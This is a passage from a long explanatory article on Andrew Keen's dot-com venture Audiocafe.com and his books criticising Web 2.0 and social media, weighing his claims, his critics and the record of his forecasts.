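# Andrew Keen: from dot-com founder to critic of Silicon Valley

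## What did Andrew Keen do before becoming a critic of the internet?

Andrew Keen, born about 1960, is a British-American writer and interviewer who ran an internet company in the 1990s and later became known as one of the internet's loudest critics. In June 2007, in WBGO's *Does the Internet Undermine Culture?* (2007), the radio host John Ydstie introduced him as a "former Internet enthusiast" who had "taken a U-turn". The segment was prompted by Keen's first book, *The Cult of the Amateur*. He has since written three more books and now hosts the interview show Keen On America.

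Keen's company was part of the dot-com boom, the surge of investment in internet companies in the late 1990s. Cybercultural, a website on the history of the web, dates the start of the collapse to March 2000. Keen later attacked Web 2.0, a name used from about 2004 for websites whose users make the content, such as blogs, Wikipedia and YouTube. This user-generated content includes text, pictures, music and video, and the people who post it are usually unpaid. Keen complained in 2007 that Web 2.0 was putting gatekeepers out of work, meaning the editors, publishers, record labels and other professionals who decide what reaches the public. A platform is a company that earns money by carrying what others make or sell, as YouTube, Facebook and Uber do.

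### London, Sarajevo and Berkeley

Keen grew up in north London and studied modern history at the University of London under Hugh Seton-Watson. According to Mediamatic's *Andrew Keen*, a speaker's profile from about 2007, he earned a first-class degree and then held a British Council fellowship at the University of Sarajevo, in what was still Yugoslavia. Keen has said that Central European novelists, above all Franz Kafka, were among his influences in those years. He then earned a master's degree in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Ken Jowitt, and afterward taught modern history and politics at Tufts, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

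Both teachers studied nationalism and communist states. Seton-Watson wrote histories of Russia and Eastern Europe and, in *Nations and States* (1977), a comparative study of how nations and nationalist movements form. Jowitt studied Leninist parties, particularly Romania's, and after 1989 wrote about what their collapse would leave behind. Keen had therefore spent years studying communism before he compared Web 2.0 with Marx's communist society in a 2006 essay for the *Weekly Standard*.

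Nearly all of this rests on Keen's word. The teachers' names and the three American posts come from an autobiographical page on Keen's blog, which was online by February 2006, and Mediamatic's profile shares whole sentences with a later biography on the same blog. Neither gives dates or ranks for the teaching. In *Interview With Andrew Keen, Author of The Cult Of The Amateur*, the reviewer Scott Butki pressed for evidence about what students believe, and Keen mentioned "my own experience as a college professor". This is also Keen's own account, but the story is ordinary and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

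### Audiocafe.com

In 1995 Keen returned to Silicon Valley and founded Audiocafe.com, which he has described in different ways. *The Great Seduction* (Powell's), the opening chapter of his 2007 book, calls it "one of the earliest digital music sites". Keen recalls there that he told a newspaper reporter, half seriously, that he wanted music to play from "every orifice", including all of Bob Dylan from a laptop and the Brandenburg Concertos from a mobile phone. A year later he gave some Canadian librarians a more modest account. *Searching for common ground with Andrew Keen* (Zuckerman, 2008) reports him saying that he started a print publication for audiophiles (hobbyists who spend heavily on high-quality recorded sound), then moved to running a website, which Amazon quickly trounced.

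Reports from the time better support the more modest account. They describe a site that published interviews and staged debates about music and high-end audio equipment, and none of them describes a download service. But they cover only the company's last year or so, and there is little evidence for 1995 to 1998 beyond Keen's recollection.

The earliest report is from late February 1999, when Keen joined entrepreneurs from Liquid Audio, GoodNoise and AudioExplosion on a panel at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco, before an audience of several hundred. (The printed date, Tuesday, February 22, fits the calendar for 2000, but the items Stereophile ran alongside the report, including one on the 41st Grammy Awards, are from 1999.) According to Stereophile's *Internet Entrepreneurs*, the panelists argued that a band could now make a master tape for under $10,000, sell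 its songs online and split the revenue evenly with the distributor, whereas a major label would pay it a few cents a disc. Keen compared the record industry to a deer panicking in the headlights of a locomotive.

Keen later defended gatekeepers such as record labels, but here he was enjoying their distress. His remark the same evening that, in the end, it is "the best-promoted music that wins out" sounds more like what he wrote in 2007.

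Keen interviewed John Atkinson, the editor of Stereophile and one of the most senior figures in hi-fi journalism, at HI-FI '99, a show that the magazine's history places in Chicago in May 1999. Stereophile's *Audio Revolution Not Far Away, Atkinson Says* summarised the conversation. Atkinson said the industry had been selling to the same audience of "graying-haired men" for 20 years, and that the entry price for good equipment was higher than in the 1960s. He was more hopeful about young people, who were making and recording more music than ever, almost all of it outside the big labels. He expected that, together with the internet, to radically open up the music business by 2005. This was mixed news at best for a website about expensive hi-fi, because the people who could afford the equipment were a small and ageing group.

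Audiocafe put much effort into events. In October 1999 it ran a café-style forum at MusicBiz-2005, a conference in Emeryville, California, where Chuck D and Thomas Dolby Robertson were to debate questions such as "Who's Really Running the Music Industry?" InternetNews' *Interactive Forum Mixes Streaming Music and Audio Leaders* (1999) named Keen as founder and chief executive, so a source from the time confirms his role. Stereophile's *Future Meets Present at MB-5 Conference* lists Audiocafe among more than a dozen sponsors. This may be the conference that Keen later recalled organising near the end of the boom, although the magazine credits David Schwarz as its producer.

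### The trouble with selling hi-fi online

Audiocafe may have planned to make money from online sales. The reports don't mention advertising, which would be the obvious guess for how it would fund its interviews and panels. In early 2000, a columnist in Stereophile (2000) called Audiocafe "yet another site that apparently intends to enter the online sales fracas". This is the best contemporary evidence, though it is only a trade journalist's impression. It fits the story about Amazon, since a site that lost to a shop was presumably trying to sell something.

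If so, a panel Audiocafe sponsored had already shown publicly why the plan would be hard. On January 7, 2000, the company sponsored a series of panels at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in Las Vegas, including one on why everybody loves music but so few people love specialty audio. The room was nearly full. Stereophile reported that almost all the panellists blamed dealers for their jargon and their snobbery about customers' taste in music. One might expect manufacturers who felt that way to welcome another way to reach customers.

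Some high-end audio manufacturers opposed selling over the internet. When a man called out that he wanted to buy Thiel loudspeakers online, Kathy Gornik, Thiel's president, replied, "I'm sorry, but you are not our customer." Thiel required every sale to take place in person. The cable maker Ray Kimber dealt harshly with any dealer he caught selling his products online. Peter Noerbaek of PBN Audio passed internet enquiries to the nearest dealer, even if it was hundreds of miles away. Stereophile pointed out that these rules hurt music lovers in small towns and rural areas, who would have benefited most from a website.

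Audio makers had reasons to ban online sales. A young company depended on shops to let people hear its equipment, and would offer dealers long credit, generous returns and free shipping to get it onto the shop floor. Dealers disliked the internet, and if they had to choose between two lines of loudspeakers, they tended to stock the one that wasn't sold online. A maker that allowed web sales therefore risked losing its existing shops for an untested channel. Luke Manley of the amplifier maker VTL argued that the ban also protected buyers, who got a proper audition, installation and service. The company behind the B&W and Rotel brands even tracked down dealers who secretly supplied unauthorised sites.

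Some brands were willing to sell online, but their arrangements may have been worse for Audiocafe than the other brands' refusals. Sony announced in late January that it would sell directly to consumers. Denon licensed online retailers, but only those with dedicated staff, their own authorised repair service and live technical support for at least 12 hours a day, six days a week. Audiocafe, a small publisher of interviews, could not easily meet those terms. Marantz and Celestion signed exclusive agreements with Hifi.com, the web arm of an established retailer. That left the approach of Coolaudio.com, a start-up that sold European brands which had struggled to enter the American market.

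A founder could also get rich by selling the company, without selling many loudspeakers. The *Stereophile* columnist explained that a few dealer agreements could make a loss-making $10 million web company worth $20 million to a buyer. This depended on finding buyers willing to pay boom prices, and there were fewer of them from March 2000.

### The closure

On his autobiographical page, Keen dated Audiocafe's closure to April 2000. Two outside sources support that date without proving it, and nothing contradicts it. The company was still sponsoring panels on January 7. In a footnote to the column about online sales, Atkinson wrote that Audiocafe had gone out of business within weeks of the issue reaching newsstands. The column opens with New Year greetings for 2000, which suggests the company closed in the first months of that year. Rochlin described the site as "now gone" in *I Internet*,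 a column for the online magazine Enjoy the Music, where he also quoted Napster's visitor numbers for the week ending May 21.

The cause of the closure is less certain. Keen blamed Amazon, at least in the 2008 talk, while Rochlin mentioned the closure alongside falling technology shares. No accounts or investor's recollection establishes the cause, and the manufacturers' ban on online sales could have closed a hi-fi shop even in a good year.

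Zuckerman had a more personal theory. In 1994 he had helped start Tripod, a website for students and recent graduates. Its editors produced better and better articles that very few people read, while the home pages members built drew ten times the traffic. It took 18 months of difficult and sometimes angry discussion before the company shifted its focus to those pages. Zuckerman suspected that Keen was "still in that angry phase". This reading is sympathetic, but it is a guess, since there is no sign that Audiocafe ever had amateur contributors it could have turned to instead.

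The failure may not have changed Keen's mind at the time. In an April 2007 interview with the *Observer*, carried by the Taipei Times (2007), he said that he "woke up" when the bubble burst and Audiocafe crashed. His book, published two months later, dates the change to a camping trip in September 2004. Both accounts could be partly true, but according to the book he was still a believer when he arrived at the camp, more than four years after the crash.

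### Investors and visitors

By 2007, the biography on Keen's blog, which Butki quoted, said the company had received "significant investment from Intel and SAP", the American chipmaker and the German business-software company. Neither this biography nor the others give an amount, so "significant" could mean almost any sum. The reports in *Stereophile* and InternetNews from 1999 and 2000 mention neither investor. The claim is plausible, because both companies invested in internet start-ups in those years and could have denied it if it were false, but it remains Keen's own claim.

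The same biography calls Audiocafe "one of the most highly trafficked websites of the late nineties", and Mediamatic's profile repeats the phrase. No known visitor figures support the claim, and taken literally it is very hard to believe. The busiest sites of the period were general ones such as Yahoo and AOL, with tens of millions of visitors a month, whereas high-end audio reached only a tiny fraction of music lovers, as *Stereophile* noted when it covered the CES panel. A magazine that followed audio websites closely would also be unlikely to have introduced one of the most visited sites in the world as "yet another site".

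Audiocafe was at least visible within its niche. The editor of the leading magazine gave it a long interview, and manufacturers came to its panels. Keen also appeared in the general press, including *Esquire* and the *Industry Standard*, according to the author's note in Penguin Random House's *Amateur hour has arrived, and the audience is running the show*. But press attention was easy to get in 1999 and is weak evidence of how many people visited a site. By 2012 the claim about its popularity was more modest, and the introduction to an interview with Keen called Audiocafe "a popular, first generation Internet company".

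### Technology jobs after 2000

Keen stayed in the industry, but as an employee rather than a founder. His autobiographical page lists a job as head of global strategic sales at Pure Depth, and others at Santa Cruz Networks, Pulse 3D, Jazziz Digital and SLO Media. The page gives no dates, and there is little outside confirmation of these jobs.

Keen was still working in high technology in the spring of 2007, after he had begun criticizing the internet, according to the *Observer*. The Week's notice of his book, *The Cult of the Amateur*, mentions a business that helped companies learn to advertise on mobile phones. Keen called himself an apostate and an insider "now on the outside", but he was still earning at least part of his living in the technology industry when the book came out.

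Keen has described these years more frankly than his publicists have. In *Andrew Keen*, a 2012 question-and-answer piece on IdeaMensch, a website about entrepreneurs, he said that his worst job was selling software that did not work, and that it taught him "sales is for losers". He did not name the employer. Asked how he had overcome a problem as an entrepreneur, he said he never had, "which is why I've failed in all my start-up ventures".

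It is unclear how seriously to take this, because Keen's answers are comic throughout, and a few questions later he described everything he said on the internet, including that interview, as a self-promotional lie. Even so, the joke about failure fits the record better than the promotional text in Porchlight Books' *About Andrew Keen*, which calls him a "serial tech entrepreneur" with "many startups". It names three: Audiocafe, an internet chat show called AfterTV, and FutureCast, a series of discussion evenings.

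## How did Keen become known as a critic of Web 2.0?

Keen became known as a critic of Web 2.0 through a magazine essay in February 2006 and the book that grew out of it, *The Cult of the Amateur*, published on June 5, 2007.

### The camping trip

The book traces Keen's change of mind to a September 2004 camping trip called FOO Camp (for "Friends of O'Reilly"), an invitation-only gathering run by Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes computer books and stages technology conferences. About 200 people camped on the lawn of the company's headquarters in Sebastopol, north of San Francisco. In the chapter that Powell's put online, Keen says he went to find out how the internet could bring more music to more people, and found that everyone else wanted to talk about "democratization". The camp's only rule was "no spectators, only participants". By the second morning he felt seasick, and he broke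 the rule by going quiet and watching.

*Foo Camp 2004* (2004), an attendee's blog post from Monday, September 13, confirms the date by describing "the past weekend" at the second FOO Camp. The attendee had a much better time than Keen, who thought everyone was broadcasting and nobody was listening. The post describes "an explosion of communication" among people who for once seemed to speak the same language.

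It is less clear whether the weekend changed Keen's mind. In his 2006 essay, he doesn't mention the camp and describes a recent lunch in Palo Alto instead. He may have decided later that the weekend was his turning point, since a conversion story makes a good first chapter.

### The blog and AfterTV

By early 2006 Keen had just launched AfterTV, a podcast chat show about media, culture and technology, and was writing a blog called The Great Seduction, where he complained about blogs. The Irish Times noted that he was "blogging enthusiastically" despite his view that blogs could pass no lasting wisdom to future generations.

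AfterTV also offered services to companies. In *The astroturf Cassandra* (2012), a hostile review for the Columbia Journalism Review, Maureen Tkacik quoted AfterTV's promise of "private and proprietary intelligence" for businesses that wanted a competitive advantage. She reported that a firm run by a former president of the Road Runner broadband service bought AfterTV in 2006. From this she guessed that Keen had started out as a front man for the cable and telephone companies, which were lobbying against net neutrality (rules to stop them favoring some internet traffic).

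That is conjecture, and Tkacik did not identify any payment to Keen for such work. Her point about disclosure is stronger. According to her, a Washington lobbying firm owned a technology website that had helped Keen's career, and he did not mention this when he wrote about the firm in his book. But he wrote about the firm to expose it as the hidden maker of a video mocking Al Gore, which he would be unlikely to do if he were working for it.

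Tkacik also found two Audiocafe press releases from 1999 that date the company's founding to November 1998, three years later than Keen does. The later date would explain why the trade press seems not to have noticed the site before 1999. Keen once said that a print publication came before the website, which might account for the gap between the dates.

### The *Weekly Standard* essay

The *Weekly Standard* put Keen's essay online on February 15, 2006, and replies followed within days, including PJ Media's *How I Learned To Stop Worrying And Love Web 2.0* (2006), dated February 20. Some accounts date the essay to 2005, but this cannot be right because the text, which CBS News republished as *Web 2.0 Is Reminiscent Of Marx*, quotes an advertisement from the January 2006 issue of a magazine.

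The comparison with Marx starts at the lunch, where the host, an entrepreneur who had once invested in Audiocafe, was pitching software that would let anyone publish blogs, films and music. He said it would help "smash the elitism" of the studios and record labels. Keen observed that his host owned a $4 million house and talked like a Marxist. In the host's story, big media was the exploiting bourgeoisie, and bloggers and podcasters were the proletariat.

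Keen then compared Web 2.0 to the communist society Marx described in *The German Ideology*. In that society, nobody has one exclusive occupation, so a person can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticize after dinner without ever becoming a hunter, a fisherman or a critic. Keen wrote that Web 2.0 made the same promise, that everyone could be a writer, a film director and a musician in a single day. He argued that Marx's fantasy had seduced a generation of European idealists and had now seduced Silicon Valley.

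Keen's comparison of Web 2.0 to Marx's vision is partly valid, since both treat specialization as confining and assume that people will flourish once they can try everything. *Keen: Web 2.0, Marxism, and Unintended Consequences* (2006), a post on Michael Zimmer's blog, noted the criticism of the comparison but said Keen had a valid point about the Web 2.0 movement's utopianism and self-absorption.

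The analogy fails on ownership. In Marx's passage, people are free to change occupations because "society regulates the general production". MySpace and YouTube were each owned by a private company that sold advertising around work its users mostly did for free. Marx would easily have recognized that as capitalism. A commenter at the blog Samizdata preferred "anarchized" to "democratized", arguing that only the barriers to entry had changed. *The German Ideology* also did not appear in full until 1932, so Marx can hardly have seduced his own contemporaries with it.

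The rest of the essay's argument doesn't depend on Marx. Keen argued that the media industries exist to "discover, nurture, and reward elite talent", and gave three works called *Vertigo* as examples. Hitchcock, he said, could not have made his film without a studio, Bono needed a record company to market his song, and W.G. Sebald would have remained an unknown professor if a good publisher had not taken his book. Keen concluded that if everyone becomes an author, there may be no audience left.

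This is a decent argument for studios but a weaker one for gatekeepers in general, because we can learn nothing from three successes about the people the system turned away. The magazine advertisement that Keen mocked made the same point about Kafka, who "toiled in obscurity and died penniless", and Keen replied with a joke about who owned kafka.com.

Bloggers disliked the essay. The journalist Jeff Jarvis titled his reply "Snobs.com". In *The Weekly Standard propagandizes for Big Media* (2006), even an admirer of the magazine was "taken aback" by the claim that big media were good and bloggers collectively bad. *Web 2.0 is Marxism?* replied to the essay and accused Keen of writing it to provoke bloggers into replying.

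### The argument of *The Cult of the Amateur*

In the book, Keen turns the complaint into an economic argument that "what is free is actually costing us a fortune". Free material from amateurs, he argues, draws audiences away from newspapers, record labels and publishers, and advertising money follows. These businesses shrink and lay off the people who did the reporting, editing and recording. Amateurs cannot do that work as well, so the public ends up with less reliable news and worse art.

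Keen had evidence that amateur media could not earn enough to fund what they displaced. Guy Kawasaki's blog, one of the world's 50 most popular, drew about 2.5 million hits in 2006 but earned only $3,350 from Google's advertising. The Register (2007) replied that Engadget, Gizmodo and other sites were making real money for their founders. It called those founders experts and experienced journalists who had spotted that the rules had changed. Their success counters Keen's pessimism about business but somewhat supports his view that expertise matters.

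The first step in Keen's argument, that amateurs took revenue from professionals, is the weak one. Keen blamed file-sharing for a drop of more than 20 percent in recorded-music sales between 2000 and 2006, but people who shared files were mostly copying professional songs, so amateur musicians had little to do with the drop. He also complained that every free listing on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, took a paid one from a local newspaper. This was a serious threat to newspapers, but amateur bloggers did not cause it.

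Prospect agreed with Keen that the internet was undermining newspapers' business but thought it made little sense to blame Wikipedia and YouTube in particular. Plagiarism Today argued that much of the decline in music, film and newspapers had other causes and had begun before broadband was common. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who had left to start Citizendium, an encyclopedia with a larger role for experts, called Keen's book a "much-needed" reality check but also incoherent. He pointed out that Keen praised Citizendium even though it too would be free. If free content ruins publishers, an expert's free article ought to do as much harm as an amateur's, and probably more.

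### The case against anonymity

Keen's second complaint was that readers could not tell who was speaking. His main example was the Gore video, a crude penguin cartoon that looked homemade and drew 120,000 viewers on YouTube. The *Wall Street Journal* traced it to DCI Group, a lobbying firm whose clients included ExxonMobil. He also cited a blogger whose praise of Wal-Mart matched the text of press releases from the company's public relations firm.

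More examples came from Wikipedia. On July 5, 2006, the day Kenneth Lay of Enron died, his entry at 10:06 a.m. gave the cause of death as apparent suicide, at 10:08 as a heart attack, at 10:11 as suicide from guilt and at 10:12 as a heart attack again. An editor known as Essjay, whom Wikipedia had trusted to settle disputes, claimed to be a tenured professor but was a 24-year-old named Ryan Jordan.

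These cases show a problem, but they don't separate amateurs from professionals as neatly as Keen wanted. Professionals made the penguin video and wrote the Wal-Mart releases. *The New Yorker*, which is famous for its fact-checkers, printed Essjay's false credentials in 2006. The Lay entry was wrong for a few minutes, which was a problem for people who read it then but much less of one for people who read it that afternoon.

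Many people worried about online anonymity at the time, including some of Keen's targets. In the spring of 2007, the blogger Kathy Sierra went into hiding after receiving death threats. According to the Taipei Times, O'Reilly and Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, then proposed a code of conduct under which people would say nothing online that they wouldn't say in person. Keen told Datamation that he wanted to go further and end anonymous posting.

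### Reviews and errors

The most prominent review, by Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times*, was favorable. Kakutani, whom CJR's *Too Much Power to the People?* (2007) described as "infamously brutal", called the book "a shrewdly argued jeremiad". She thought Keen wrote "with acuity and passion" about the blurring of fact and opinion, and eloquently about the damage to traditional media. But she found the later chapters on gambling and pornography generic and moralistic, and his scorn for self-published writers "churlish and elitist".

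People who worked on the web were much harsher. Xeni Jardin of the group blog Boing Boing debated Keen on the radio and called him the Ann Coulter of Web 2.0, after the American conservative polemicist, according to *Keen not so sharp, Lessig takes him down* (2007). O'Reilly said Keen was "pure and simple looking for an angle" to stir up controversy and sell a book, and that his rants had no substance. He made the remarks in *The Truth According to Wikipedia*, a Dutch documentary by IJsbrand van Veelen that premiered in Amsterdam in April 2008.

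Keen had already partly admitted the charge. He told Datamation that the book was an intentionally provocative polemic that made no claim to balance, and that he expected better books to follow. But O'Reilly's remark does not address the book's argument, which could be right even if Keen wanted to sell copies. Keen appeared at length in the film, where he argued that without experts as gatekeepers a community may simply invent its own truths. Erick Schonfeld of TechCrunch thought Keen came out the winner, but objected that he had ignored the possibility that Wikipedia's contributors were experts, or became experts by working on its articles.

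In the essay, Keen had called Lawrence Lessig, a Stanford law professor who campaigned for looser copyright, an "intellectual property communist". Lessig did engage with the book's details in his review, which he ironically headlined "BRILLIANT!". He treated the book as a self-parody that proved readers should not trust print either, because a publisher and its editors had let so many errors through. He then set up a wiki where anyone could add to the list of mistakes.

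The most serious item on the list was Keen's claim that Lessig praised the appropriation of intellectual property. Lessig answered that he had never praised piracy, and cited nine pages of his book *Free Culture* that describe it as wrong. On the wiki's discussion page, LessigWiki's *Talk:TheKeenReader* (2007), a reader then cited a March 2004 *Wired* column in which Lessig had written that "many kinds of piracy are useful and productive". In the same column, Lessig had called some piracy "plainly wrong". So Keen misdescribed Lessig's position, but Lessig's denial was too sweeping. Readers also told Lessig to drop a complaint about Keen's grammar, which they found petty.

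The quarrel continued in person. According to Boing Boing's *Lessig publicly humiliates Andrew Keen* (2008), Lessig asked Keen during a panel to cite a single instance of what he had alleged, and Keen sat silent. Keen later wrote on his blog that he had put the question to his readers, who agreed with him. Boing Boing was not neutral, but if its account is right, Keen asked his readers to check his facts despite his criticism of crowds.

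Others found mistakes on their own subjects. Joseph Reagle, who was writing a dissertation about Wikipedia, argued in *Keen's misunderstanding?* that Keen's summary of a dispute involving the climate scientist William Connolley was "very misleading", as far as he could identify the case without references to online sources. Plagiarism Today found the book "filled with errors" that even a casual reader could notice. These errors do not affect Keen's economic argument, but they damage his book more than they would most books because it argues that edited work is more accurate.

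*Keen review* (2007), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, offered a small counterexample. The reviewer, an amateur, had made a web page of information that a company had never put online. The company began referring people to the page, which is how the *Wall Street Journal* found the information.

### Shirky's reply

Boing Boing's *Shirky explains why Keen is a Luddite* (2007) reproduces a passage in which Clay Shirky, who wrote about the social effects of the internet, agreed with Keen that the new freedom to publish would destabilize some older institutions and destroy others. But he thought Keen was wrong to believe in a "third way", in which society would adopt the internet without letting amateurs do as they liked with it. Shirky argued that the whole purpose of the technology was to give people new abilities, and that most people are amateurs at most things.

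Shirky also admitted a gap in his own side's argument. Rosenberg (2007), in *Links for July 6th*, quoted him as saying that the "hard question" in the book was what to do about the negative effects of freedom. Shirky found it easy to tell newspapers to stop whining, but harder to say what anyone should do about websites that encouraged anorexia, or about terrorist networks that the internet had made more robust. This seems a better version of Keen's case than the one about bad art, though Keen had spent far more of his energy on bloggers.

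### Keen's answers

When Butki asked whether it was hypocritical to blog against blogs, Keen told Blogcritics that he had no objection to blogs that helped sell physical products such as books, but objected to amateur blogs as a substitute for reliable journalism. He denied being a Luddite, saying he owned four computers and couldn't have written the book without the internet. He named email, professional podcasts and Soccernet.com as the three best things online.

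This position is narrower than the book's. Few of his critics thought blogs could replace newspapers altogether. David Weinberger wrote in HuffPost that he agreed traditional media developed talent and produced a fairly steady supply of valuable work.

Keen also said education was part of the remedy. In TechRadar's *Web 2.0 critic Andrew Keen*, he said that people had a civic responsibility to read newspapers, and that the *San Francisco Chronicle* had just laid off a quarter of its staff. When the interviewer suggested that newspapers might find new ways to make money, Keen called this optimistic and said American papers might be disappearing.

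### The 25-year forecast

Keen was less cautious in a talk at Google on the day the book came out. He said that if people kept giving content away or stealing it, in 25 years (2032) there would be no professional music, newspaper or publishing industries.

Keen's forecast about music was wrong. The Recording Industry Association of America put U.S. recorded-music revenue at about $10.7 billion in 2007. Revenue fell below $7 billion in the mid-2010s, when his forecast looked fairly accurate, but rose to $17.7 billion in 2024. After inflation, that is roughly a tenth more than in 2007, though still more than a third below the 1999 peak.

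Publishing has also held up, though it may well have shrunk a little. The Association of American Publishers estimated sales of about $25 billion for 2007 and $32.5 billion for 2024, but it changed its methods in between, and inflation would more than cancel the increase.

Keen's predictions came closest to being right about newspapers. The Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom employees at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. In 2023, researchers at Northwestern University estimated that the country had lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005. A professional newspaper industry still exists, and probably will in 2032, but many towns no longer have a paper.

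Keen could fairly say that his forecast for music depended on listeners continuing to expect all their music for free. They had stopped expecting that by 2024, when about two-thirds of American music revenue came from paid streaming subscriptions. This defense preserves the forecast's logic but makes it less impressive, since the industry escaped by charging for music online. Newspaper advertising went largely to Craigslist, Google and Facebook, with little going to amateur reporters.

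### Keen's own review

In November 2024 Keen returned to the book on his interview show, Keen On America, with the writer David Masciotra as guest host. Masciotra called it prescient, but Keen preferred to discuss what it had got "blatantly wrong", according to the show's notes. His example was his dismissal of Google's $1.65 billion purchase of YouTube. YouTube's advertising revenue in 2024 was about $36 billion, more than 20 times that price.

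Keen had doubted that sites like YouTube would generate as much revenue as the industries they were undermining, but he badly underestimated what a platform could earn from other people's videos. He and Masciotra still agreed that Web 2.0 had damaged culture and politics. The notes also include the idea of a new version for the book's 20th anniversary, updated for AI.

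## What did the three later books argue, and how did Keen's view change?

Keen's first book blamed amateurs for taking work from professionals. His next three mostly blamed the companies that run the internet, first for destroying privacy and then for destroying jobs. The last of the three focuses on solutions.

### *Digital Vertigo*

In *Digital Vertigo*, Keen (2012) argues that social networks such as Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn make people visible but take away the privacy and solitude they need to think for themselves. He takes this idea from John Stuart Mill, who feared in *On Liberty* (1859) that public opinion would crush independent minds. In the opening chapter, Keen recounts a disagreement in Oxford with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Keen told him that some people want to be let alone, and Hoffman replied, following Aristotle, that man is by nature a social animal.

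The book's main image is the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1787. Cells line the outside of a circular building, and an inspector in the middle can see into every cell without being seen. Since the prisoners never know when someone is watching, they have to behave as if someone always is. One person can therefore control hundreds, and the inspector's post could be empty for part of the day. Bentham thought the design would suit factories, schools and hospitals too.

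Keen argues that social networks are a Panopticon with room for everyone. But nobody forces people to post on Facebook, and Keen acknowledged this when he wrote that what we once saw as a prison "is now considered as a playground". That may be true, but it undermines much of the comparison. Bentham's prison worked because the inmates were afraid of someone they couldn't see. People who post holiday pictures want an audience, usually know roughly who is in it, and can look at those people's pictures in return.

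The companies resemble Bentham's inspector more closely than users' friends do. Facebook can see nearly everything people do on its site, and users cannot see what it does with the information. But Bentham wanted prisoners to remember the inspector and restrain themselves, whereas an advertising company does best if users forget it is watching and carry on.

Keen is also careless with the history. He puts Krichev, where Bentham wrote his letters about the Panopticon, in Crimea, but it is in what is now Belarus. He calls the architect of the Oxford prison a disciple of Bentham's theories of surveillance, but the architect, William Blackburn, died in 1790, a year before Bentham published the letters.

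### Could people just leave?

Keen's best example shows how hard it is to say whether users have a choice. He was standing in front of Bentham's corpse, on display at University College London, and was about to tweet "I update, therefore I am not" when his Twitter app asked for permission to publish his location. Keen writes that the phone wanted to betray him. But the app had asked first, and he avoided sharing his location by switching the phone off.

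Publishers Weekly's review of *Digital Vertigo* (2012) objected that people can opt out of social media entirely. Keen had partly done so, closing his personal Facebook account in September 2011. Chan (2013) gave the best reply in another review of the book, arguing that information on these networks is public by default and users have to make an effort to keep it private. Staying away also has disadvantages, because job-seekers need LinkedIn and colleges look at applicants' Facebook pages. This is convincing about LinkedIn, but less so about Twitter, which few people needed to find work.

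Keen thought he was one of those few. He describes grabbing attention on Twitter and Facebook as his job, and calls himself "a wannabe Jeremy Bentham". In *Digital Vertigo*, a scathing review for Times Higher Education, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2012) wrote, "If hypervisibility is a trap, Keen would very much like to get caught." This is funny and probably fair, but it doesn't refute the book. Keen dislikes social media but still needs it for his work, which is some evidence for Chan's point.

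The evidence that social networks make people lonely is thin. In its review of *Digital Vertigo*, the Christian Science Monitor complained that Keen cited a 2007 study in which the heaviest social networkers felt less involved in their communities, but ignored many studies that found the opposite. He did discuss one of these, a 2011 Pew Research Center survey in which Facebook users had more close relationships than the average American. He dismissed it for failing to define friendship, but Pew had asked people whom they discussed important matters with, which seems a sensible way to count close friends.

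Keen supported a Senate bill that would have let people refuse online tracking, but he thought the market and new technology might protect privacy better than the law. The failure of Blippy, a network on which people published their credit-card purchases, gave him some grounds for this. It had raised $13 million, but almost nobody wanted it. He also hoped that Google would become a "corporate paragon of privacy" with its new network, Google+. Google closed Google+ to the public in 2019, after disclosing flaws that could have exposed the private details of millions of users.

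### *The Internet Is Not the Answer*

Keen's third book, published in January 2015, is mainly about money. In an interview for the radio programme *Here & Now*, he said the internet was worsening inequality, unemployment and surveillance. He blamed a "winner-take-all" economy in which a few companies take most of the income.

This happens because a network becomes more useful as it grows. Ten members can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Newcomers therefore tend to join the largest network, which makes it larger still. Advertisers follow, and the company learns more about its users and can charge more for each advertisement. Serving one more person costs almost nothing, so revenue can grow much faster than staff. The users supply the posts and pictures that attract everybody else, but most of them earn nothing.

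Keen compared this economy to a lottery in which everyone may buy a ticket but only one person in a million wins. When he made a similar case in a debate, the entertainment lawyer Ken Hertz answered that the music business had always been like that. According to HuffPost, Hertz said that ten years earlier the industry had released 32,000 albums a year, of which only 250, less than 1 percent, sold more than 10,000 copies. This is a good answer to the claim that musicians began to fail because of the internet, but a weaker one about companies, since an unsuccessful musician in 2004 could still choose among many labels and shops.

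### Kodak and Instagram

The book's most famous passage compares Kodak, which filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, with Instagram, a photo-sharing app that Facebook agreed to buy three months later for $1 billion. Keen visited Rochester, New York, where Kodak is based, and found boarded-up shops and homeless people pushing carts along empty streets. The Observer's *The Internet Is Not The Answer by Andrew Keen* (2015) attributed much of the disagreement about the book to this comparison.

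Keen was not the first to contrast Kodak with Instagram. Lewis (2012) did so in *Instagram, Kodak and the end of innovation*, within days of Instagram's sale. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier did the same in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in a passage that Kaul quotes. Lanier wrote that Kodak had more than 140,000 employees and was worth $28 billion, while Instagram had 13 employees. According to PopMatters' *History Works Against Andrew Keen's Latest Diatribe Against the Internet*, Keen used almost the same figures.

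The Instagram figures are sound. King (2020) also counts "a baker's dozen" of employees in *Book Review*, a review of a later history of the company. Facebook paid partly in its own shares, which lost value before the deal closed, so the final price was closer to $700 million.

The book's figures for Kodak need qualifying. Selinger (2015), in *Blaming the Internet Is Not the Answer*, reports the book's number as 145,000 unionized workers in 1989. Kodak employed about that many people worldwide at its peak in the late 1980s, but it was well known for keeping unions out of its American plants. Its Rochester workforce peaked at about 60,000. The worldwide total also included a chemicals business that Kodak later spun off and a drug company that it sold, so many of those jobs moved to other owners rather than disappearing. The $28 billion is close to Kodak's highest stock-market value, which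 it reached in the late 1990s, when it already had far fewer employees.

On these figures, Kodak was worth about $200,000 per employee and Instagram about $77 million, but this compares a mature manufacturer with an 18-month-old start-up. Instagram also depended on phones and servers that other companies' employees made and ran. Selinger pointed out that many of the phone workers were in China and poorly paid, which is a different problem from having no job.

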